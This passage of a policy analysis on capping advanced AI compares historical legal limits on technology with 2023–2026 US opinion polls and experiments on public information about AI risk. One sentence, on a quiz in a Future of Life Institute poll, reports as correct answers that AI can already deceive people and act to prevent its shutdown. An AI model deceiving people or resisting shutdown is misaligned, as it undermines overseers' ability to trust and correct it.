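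A pause that included authoritarian states would answer Amodei's worry about them. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would not, his case against one rests on AI's benefits and on his confidence that developers can make it safe. A pause would delay the benefits, and some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely a disaster is, and neither man gives a probability in this exchange.

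## Earlier legal limits on technology

Twentieth-century governments set legal limits on nuclear tests, warships, biological weapons and research on human embryos. Some of these limits held for decades, while others failed without outsiders noticing. That century's campaign for a nuclear freeze and a television film about nuclear war are evidence of how much an alarmed public can change policy.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

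The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, is the closest precedent for capping a proxy. To restrain each other's warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground test explosions. From 31 March 1976, neither country could test a weapon above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT).

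The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that his country's weapons officials first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, a few at 500 kilotons and so on down. The delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than the Soviet government would accept. A former aide to Henry Kissinger later said that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger had agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and that President Nixon asked for 150 at the summit. Timerbaev heard this account second-hand but thinks it fairly reliable.

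Neither country gave up much, because by the early 1970s both had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. They had still carried out 25 tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, 18 of them Soviet.

Each side had to judge the other's tests from a distance, by the waves they sent through the Earth. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

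log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × seismic magnitude − 4.95

In the years after 1976, the largest Soviet tests rose to a magnitude of about 6.2. In Nevada, that would have meant roughly 630 kilotons, four times the limit. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, whereas the rock under the main Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes, and the size of the correction decided whether the Soviet Union looked guilty:

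| Correction to a magnitude of 6.2 | Calculated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, used by the US government from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, from one method of estimating the difference | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, preferred by Evernden and Marsh | 173 kilotons |

Critics attacked the official correction from both sides. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of using it to hide violations. Evernden and Marsh thought it was much too small and blamed it for the Reagan administration's claims that the Soviet Union was cheating. Even with their own correction, the five largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, which they attributed to possible errors in the formula or differences in the rock. A later calibration in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) supports them. Its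 formula for the Soviet site converts a magnitude of 6.2 into almost exactly 150 kilotons, although Sykes had also recalculated the magnitudes.

American yield estimates also contained random error. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to Congress, notes that officials often described the estimates as accurate to a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons meant that the true yield was probably between 75 and 300. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. The administration still told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

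Such errors hide cheating less well than they seem to. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 225-kiloton test would have about a one-in-eight chance of reading below 150 kilotons. If the errors are random and independent, the chance that three such tests would all read below 150 is about 0.2 per cent. But a wrong geological correction shifts every reading in the same direction, so more tests don't cancel it out.

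The Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes the understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. By April 1985, the United States had sent 13 inquiries about suspicious tests and the Soviet Union had sent eight. Timerbaev says the two governments sent these inquiries quietly and that little came of them.

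### Measuring on site

The United States wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests with its own equipment at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable and shortened the electrical circuit, and engineers calculated the yield from how fast this happened. The Office of Technology Assessment put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. It thought seismic readings could be about as accurate, without keeping foreign staff at the site, once both sides had calibrated their instruments on explosions of known size.

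In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its explosions. According to Sykes, press reports gave on-site readings of 115 and 122 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, and the official figures were still secret in 1991. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, got 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. This result supported the method that had cleared the disputed tests, although it did not remeasure any of them. The American explosion caused some embarrassment. According to Timerbaev, the head of the Soviet side of the experiment said in 2005 that it had reached 180 kilotons, above the agreed limit.

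New protocols in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signing. Both countries had announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime, and the best seismic evidence indicates that they did.

A limit on tests is still some way from a limit on weapons. In 1983 the United States brought into service the B83 bomb, with a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, although it could no longer test a weapon at that yield. Accuracy also replaced explosive power. A standard formula for attacks on hardened targets, such as missile silos, makes a warhead's effectiveness proportional to:

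yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect as increasing its yield eightfold, so a 150-kiloton warhead can be as effective as a 1,200-kiloton one that lands twice as far from the target. Better guidance therefore reduced the limit's military value, much as better algorithms reduce the effect of a cap on training compute. The treaty may still have done some good. Sykes (1987) argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that complying with it had restrained Soviet warhead development.

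The treaty also left out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals or storing gas, because the Soviet programme was still growing. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same 150-kiloton limit for each of these explosions. Nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon, so the negotiators classified explosions by location, counting those at test sites as weapon tests and all others as peaceful. A state could have tested a weapon design away from its test sites and called the explosion peaceful, but the same yield limit would have applied.

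Public information had influence mainly through scientists outside the government. Sykes wrote for *Scientific American*, and Evernden and Marsh wrote for *Physics Today*, which gave Congress and the press an account of the evidence other than the government's. But few voters could have explained what a geological correction was, and the governments kept the most useful data secret.

The treaty remains in force and could matter again. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests has not taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 particular countries, and eight of them have not ratified it, while Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

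### Battleships by the ton

Five naval powers agreed on limits that were much easier to observe. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan could keep 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

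There were no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign officers could watch, so nobody could secretly build a second fleet. A ship's weight was harder to judge by sight. In 1936 the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to enter a British dock at Gibraltar, where the British discovered that she was well over the 10,000 tons allowed for a cruiser.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, so the powers competed in building cruisers of just under 10,000 tons with the largest permitted guns. The London treaty of 1930 then limited total cruiser tonnage as well. Japan responded by building the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, so that the ships counted as light cruisers, and later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones. The Washington treaty also let the United States and Japan turn unfinished battlecruisers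 into aircraft carriers. Carriers proved more important in the next war than battleships, which the treaty had limited most strictly.

Publicity helped create the treaty. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships that each of the three largest navies should scrap. Diplomats usually made such offers in private. Newspapers and peace groups welcomed the plan, which made it hard for any delegation to reject it outright. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew how small a fleet Tokyo would accept.

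In Japan, public information later undermined support for the treaty. Naval officers and nationalist writers presented Japan's lower limit as a humiliation, and the government demanded equality. After failing to get it, Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits two years later. It then began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The treaty had prevented an expensive battleship race for over a decade, but this depended on Japan's leaders believing they were better off inside it.

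### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons. States may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines. As a result, an inspector could find identical tanks of bacteria in a lawful factory and an unlawful one.

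The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

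In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and proof came only after the Cold War. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

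This record should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 15 years before its first senior defector reached the West, there was one such defection in 450,000 person-years. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of defecting each year, there would have been about 9,000 defections. But most staff knew only their own part of the programme, and Soviet citizens could not freely leave the country or speak to foreigners. An engineer in California can do both, but a state that defied an AI treaty might well treat its engineers more as the Soviet Union treated its biologists.

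Voters had little to do with either the Biological Weapons Convention or its failure. In 1968, thousands of sheep died near a US chemical weapons test site, and the outcry made chemical and biological weapons a political embarrassment in the United States. Soviet citizens had no comparable chance to object. The convention still has no inspection system. Negotiations on one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing among other things that inspections would fail to catch violations and would expose commercial secrets.

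### Fourteen days

Britain's limit on embryo research began with a public argument. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. Its 1984 report recommended limiting research on human embryos to the first 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line of cells that marks the start of an individual body, appears at about that point. After that, an embryo can't normally split into twins.

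A limit of 14 days was defensible on biological grounds, but biology didn't require it. Someone who thinks that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation has no reason to accept the fifteenth day as the boundary, and three committee members opposed all research on embryos. The limit's great practical advantage was that anyone could apply it, since a laboratory knows when it fertilised an egg and can count the days.

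Parliament nearly chose a total ban instead. In 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists, doctors and patients' families then founded a campaign called Progress to explain the research to politicians and the public. They emphasised how the research could help infertile couples and families with inherited diseases. Opponents campaigned just as hard, and accused scientists of using the new word "pre-embryo" to make the subject sound harmless. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

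The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a licensing authority and set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for keeping an embryo past the limit. Public education helped to pass the law, but mostly by persuading people to permit more embryo research than they would have in 1985. Campaigners for AI ceilings hope to persuade people to permit less. Other things also changed between 1985 and 1990, including the membership of the Commons and the medical evidence, so nobody can say how many votes public education won.

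For 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change the rule soon grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments in 2021, and the British licensing authority has since backed an extension to 28 days. Scientists can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells without a fertilised egg, which the Act's drafters had not foreseen.

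### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze had far more public support than most campaigns to limit a technology can expect. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, around 70 per cent of Americans agreed, and voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held votes on them in November 1982. The following May, the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, but later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

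Three weeks after the Senate vote, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys the area around Kansas City. Several research teams surveyed the same people, or comparable samples, before and after the broadcast. They generally found that viewers thought and worried more about nuclear war and were more pessimistic about surviving one, but their views on arms policy changed very little.

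There are several possible reasons. Support for a freeze was already high, and weeks of publicity may have influenced people before the first survey. ABC followed the film immediately with a discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy. The film also showed that nuclear war would be terrible, which both sides already believed. Supporters of the freeze could conclude that the country needed fewer missiles, while supporters of President Reagan could conclude that it needed a stronger deterrent.

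Reagan drew something like the second conclusion. He saw the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. A year later he won re-election, carrying 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles, which went further than a freeze for those weapons.

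Historians disagree about how much credit the public deserves. Lawrence Wittner gives a large share to the peace movement, which he thinks forced leaders to seek agreements. Beth Fischer dates the change in Reagan's approach to late 1983 and stresses his own fear of nuclear war, heightened by the film and by a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev. These accounts could all be partly right, but if Fischer is right, the film may have mattered most through its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David.

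### Comparing the cases

| Limit | Could others measure compliance? | Who had to comply | Commercial value of what it forbade | Did it precede the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton test limit | Yes, with large errors before 1988 | Two states | Very little | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Ships yes, exact weights poorly | Five states | Some, for shipyards | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly | Every member state | Very little, though medicine uses the same equipment | No |
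| 14-day limit | Yes, through licences and inspection | Licensed laboratories in Britain | Very little so far | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze (never adopted) | Disputed | Two states | Some, for arms makers | No |

Measurability seems to have mattered most. The two arms treaties that limited a measurable quantity held fairly well while they were in force, but the Soviet Union violated the one without inspection on an enormous scale. Imperfect measurement was enough for the test limit because each side could detect a large violation and had a channel for asking about smaller ones. Japan still left the naval treaty, despite its measurable limits, once its government wanted a larger fleet.

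Having only two parties made the test treaty easier to agree on. Their delegations drafted everything except the numerical limit in about three weeks. An AI agreement could also start with two governments, but companies would have to comply too, and they have more to lose than a weapons laboratory did.

The commercial value column is the most worrying for a capability ceiling, because none of these limits took away a product that earned its makers tens of billions of dollars a year. The British Act comes closest. Parliament allowed fertility treatment, which people would pay for, and banned research on later-stage embryos, which nobody could yet do. A ban on superintelligence would be similar if it left today's models on the market. The Sanders–Casar bill would differ, because its precursor traits probably cover models already in use.

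The 14-day limit on embryo research was easy to adopt because nobody could yet keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. It did not get in scientists' way until 2016, so nobody had tested before then whether they would accept it. They obeyed it, but some began asking Parliament to extend it. A ceiling set above today's AI could likewise look stable for years and then meet its first real opposition just as it began to restrict development.

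Five cases are too few to separate these causes, because four features with two possible values each allow 16 combinations, most of which don't occur in the table. The choice of cases also biases the result. People remember limits that caused a dramatic quarrel or a scandal and forget proposals that never got out of committee, and including those failures would make legal limits look less achievable. The table also leaves out some successes that drew little attention, such as the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. That treaty may have held because few governments wanted to do what it forbade. The same may be true of the test limit, which both sides accepted after finishing their largest warheads.

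Software differs from all of these in ways that mostly make violations easier to commit and hide. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a navy has to build each battleship. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but the only outward signs of a training run are heat and electricity use, which look much like those of other work in a data centre.

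The negotiators of the test treaty could also tighten their limit as measurement improved. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting a stricter treaty at 10 kilotons, a level that seismologists could already monitor well, and lowering the limit once they knew what a network of stations inside the Soviet Union could detect. A compute cap would have to come down even if monitoring did not improve. However, AI inspectors could start at the few factories that make advanced chips, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention never had such a starting point.

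## Opinion surveys

In September 2026, a ban on superintelligence had almost as much support in one American poll as the nuclear freeze had in the early 1980s. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill shortly after its sponsors announced it. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25 per cent were opposed. Even among Republicans, 63 per cent supported both measures.

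The Senate still rejected the freeze. People can support a limit without knowing much about AI or considering the issue important, and the surveys measure support better than they measure knowledge or importance.

### Support for limits

Other polls from the same autumn found less support for stopping. In a September Politico survey, 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down.

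The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed this and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over such a system.

Questions about the pace of AI give steadier results. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said about right and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, but only 19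 per cent thought the pace was about right and 16 per cent said they were not sure.

A clear majority also wants more government action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent wanted the states to. The other third were unsure, so many voters probably have no firm view on whether Congress should override state AI laws.

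The most detailed earlier survey is a poll of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. About 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. About another 34 per cent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe.

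Those answers separate two legal forms that the Data for Progress question combined. Only the 30 per cent clearly wanted a permanent ban, while the 34 per cent wanted something closer to a conditional restriction. Someone in the second group could reasonably have supported the Sanders–Casar bill for its pause and tolerated its ban.

Two surveys from 2023 found support for limiting AI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, in which 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, runs the other survey, called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses AIMS data to compare support for "soft" limits, which slow AI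 down, and "strong" ones, which ban certain systems. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average response was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans.

The small difference in support is surprising, because a ban is far more drastic than a slowdown. People who supported one also tended to support the other. Perhaps many were expressing general unease about AI and would have agreed with almost any statement in favor of restraining it.

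| Pollster | Date | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico | September 2026 | Americans | Pause more advanced models or continue development | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
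| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | Adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much" to regulate AI | 68%, 22%, 8% |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
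| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | September 2023 | 1,118 adults | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% agree |
| AIMS | May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | Average of 4.66 out of 7 |

### Whether support is growing

Most of these polls can't show a trend because no two of them ask the same question. In 2025, 30 per cent wanted superhuman AI never to exist, and in 2026, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence. This doesn't mean that opposition nearly doubled, because the 2026 figure could also include people who wanted proof of safety first.

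Annenberg repeated its question, mostly to the same people. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 per cent in the spring of 2026 to 68 per cent in the summer, a change well within the margin of error. Support for regulation was high in both surveys and may not have changed.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, towns and cities, 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties.

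ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. More than half of the officials (52 per cent) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30 per cent felt adequately informed. Their agreement is also weak evidence of support for ceilings, because "regulated" could mean anything from a privacy rule to a ban. The specific policies most of them supported were measures such as data privacy, retraining for workers, and rules to make deployed systems safe and fair.

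The partisan gap in public opinion may have widened again. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in October, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. Between the two polls, President Trump spoke out against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, the two pollsters used different questions and samples, and CBS News reported in September that views on AI did not closely follow party.

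### How wording changes the answer

The Data for Progress and Politico polls came out in the same month, but one found a 43-point lead for limits and the other a 17-point lead. Part of the difference comes from people who took no side, about 7 per cent in the first poll and 21 per cent in the second. Among those who took a side, support for limits was still higher in the first poll, at 73 per cent compared with 61 per cent in the second.

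The form of the question probably explains much of the remaining difference between the polls. Data for Progress described a bill and asked whether people supported it, while Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development. The pause in the Data for Progress poll would end once a regulator had set rules, which sounds more reasonable than a pause with no stated end. Likely voters may also differ from the public as a whole.

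People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit that survey researchers call agreement bias. The AIMS survey offers a rare chance to measure it, because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". The average was 4.90 for the first and 3.40 for the second. On a scale from 1 to 7, perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30. If agreement bias raised both scores equally, it added 0.15 to each:

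(4.90 + 3.40 − 8) ÷ 2 = 0.15

Corrected for agreement bias, support would then be 4.75, still clearly above the neutral score of 4, so the bias would account for about a sixth of the apparent support for slowing AI down. The statements about bans had no opposite version, but even a bias several times as large would leave their average scores above neutral.

Unfamiliar terms are probably a bigger problem. In a German government survey from June 2023, only about 23 per cent of respondents had heard of the EU's planned AI law, but just 8 per cent answered "don't know" when asked whether it was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Most of those who gave an opinion must have been judging a law they had just learned about.

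Pollsters can reduce this problem by explaining their terms, but the explanation may influence people's answers. Before asking about superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute told poll respondents that many researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. This description is reasonably balanced, but most voters have never read one like it, so the answers may not match what the wider public thinks.

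Poll results also depend on how answers are grouped. Politico's finding that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity includes everyone who rated the risk from "moderate" to "certain". In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results could be accurate if about 30 per cent of people see a moderate risk. A campaigner who quotes only the 63 per cent figure makes the public sound much more frightened than it is.

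Few of these questions mention the downsides of a limit. In the CBS News poll, most respondents wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A strict American ceiling could force a choice between these goals, and some supporters of a pause might then oppose it.

### Salience

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high ratings to the environment and the economy. Because people can call every issue important, these ratings don't show how much AI matters to them compared with prices, health care and other issues that decide their votes. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask them to rank the issues.

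In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to switch their vote because of it.

Opinions about AI also don't seem very settled. Annenberg asked 1,241 people the same questions twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Some of the change comes from people choosing "somewhat" one month and "very" another, but firm convictions should produce a higher correlation.

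Opinion moved a long way on one subject, new data centres. Opposition to building them "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys, and people who answered both shifted by about the same amount. People can picture a data centre near their homes, affecting their water and electricity bills. This may help a bill like Sanders's moratorium on construction more than it helps a ban on superintelligence. But a resident who objects to the noise would be just as happy if the company built its data centre in the next state, which would not limit AI's capabilities.

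The risks that worry most people are more familiar than extinction. In the ABC News poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A capability ceiling could address hacking directly but would do much less to protect jobs, because models that are already legal could replace many workers.

### Knowledge, risk and trust

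Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll had to identify which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15 per cent got no more than seven. Among the high scorers, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the low scorers. But high scorers were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI for 91 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent of the low scorers.

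High scorers also preferred different policies from low scorers. They most supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, which a company may sell only after showing that they are safe and effective. An immediate pause ranked second among low scorers but was not in high scorers' top three. Better-informed people may therefore lean towards allowing AI once it meets set conditions, although the rankings don't show how many people in each group supported a pause.

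People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly answered quite differently from those who scored high on the test. Unrestricted development had the support of 46 per cent of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert and 52 per cent of people who work in AI, compared with 39 per cent of low scorers. The low scorers were also the only group by test score whose first choice to decide how to develop advanced AI was the technology companies.

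The test is also biased. Its correct answers include that AI can already deceive people and can act to prevent someone from shutting it down, so anyone who knew these things both scored higher and had more reason to worry. A test on how neural networks work might have shown a weaker link with concern, or none.

Perceived risk predicts support for limits on AI better than general education does. Bullock and colleagues found no link between education and support for either slowing AI down or banning certain systems. But people whose sense of risk was 1.6 points higher on the seven-point scale tended to score almost a point higher on support for bans, even after controlling for trust, age, politics and other differences. Trust was a weaker predictor. Support for limits was somewhat higher among people who trusted the government to regulate AI and somewhat lower among those who trusted AI itself.

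The German survey suggests that support for AI regulation is related to people's politics and their views of the law itself. Of the 1,506 respondents, all aged 14 and over, 90 per cent said there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. Fixing one answer shows how the probabilities of the rest change.

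Opinions on whether the EU's planned law was strict enough accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in support for legal requirements. Voting intention accounted for 13 per cent, and recent exposure to AI in the media accounted for 12 per cent. How well informed people felt accounted for only 0.5 per cent. Support was 93 per cent among those who thought the law too weak and 73 per cent among those who thought it too strict. It was 94 per cent among left-wing voters and 88 per cent among right-wing voters.

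These differences are modest because nearly everyone wanted some legal requirement, even if only for labels on AI-generated pictures. The direction of the main causal link is also open to doubt. Someone who dislikes regulation in general will call the EU's law too strict and reject legal requirements, without either opinion causing the other.

Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study in Singapore by Pande and Taeihagh, which linked people's acceptance of autonomous AI systems to how risky they thought the systems were and how much they trusted the government to regulate them. If such trust makes people more willing to accept AI, as seems likely, a competent regulator could reduce demand for a ban. However, the study examined acceptance of AI systems rather than views on limiting their capabilities.

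The correlation between knowledge of AI and support for limits does not show that teaching people about AI would change their support. The high scorers in the Future of Life Institute's poll were older, better educated and richer than the low scorers, and any of these differences could affect their opinions. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it. To test whether teaching has an effect, researchers have to give information to a randomly chosen part of a sample and compare its answers with everyone else's.

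## Experiments on informing the public

Messages about AI's dangers make people somewhat more worried, and a few small studies suggest they can also raise support for a pause. There is little evidence on whether they affect support for permanent bans. The largest experiments mainly measured how dangerous people think AI is, and the studies that measured support for a pause had no control group.

In these experiments, one group sees a text or video, which researchers call an information treatment, and a control group sees nothing or something unrelated. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should be similar on average in age, education, politics and prior knowledge. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the message is the likely cause.

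Suppose 1,000 people read an article about AI risk and another 1,000 don't. Afterwards, 52 per cent of the readers support a pause, compared with 45 per cent of the others, so the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.044

The true effect is therefore probably between 3 and 11 points. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 20 points, too wide to rule out that the article had no effect.

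Some researchers instead survey the same people before and after they see a message. This needs fewer participants, but people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Some people also change their answers for no particular reason when asked the same question twice.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, that warned of catastrophe. Other groups read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines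 in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024, and by 0.25 points in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In May, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger June experiment.

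Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of these would appear confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop in May narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that institutions could still be distracted. A parliamentary committee has limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence could displace one on biased hiring software even if voters cared about both.

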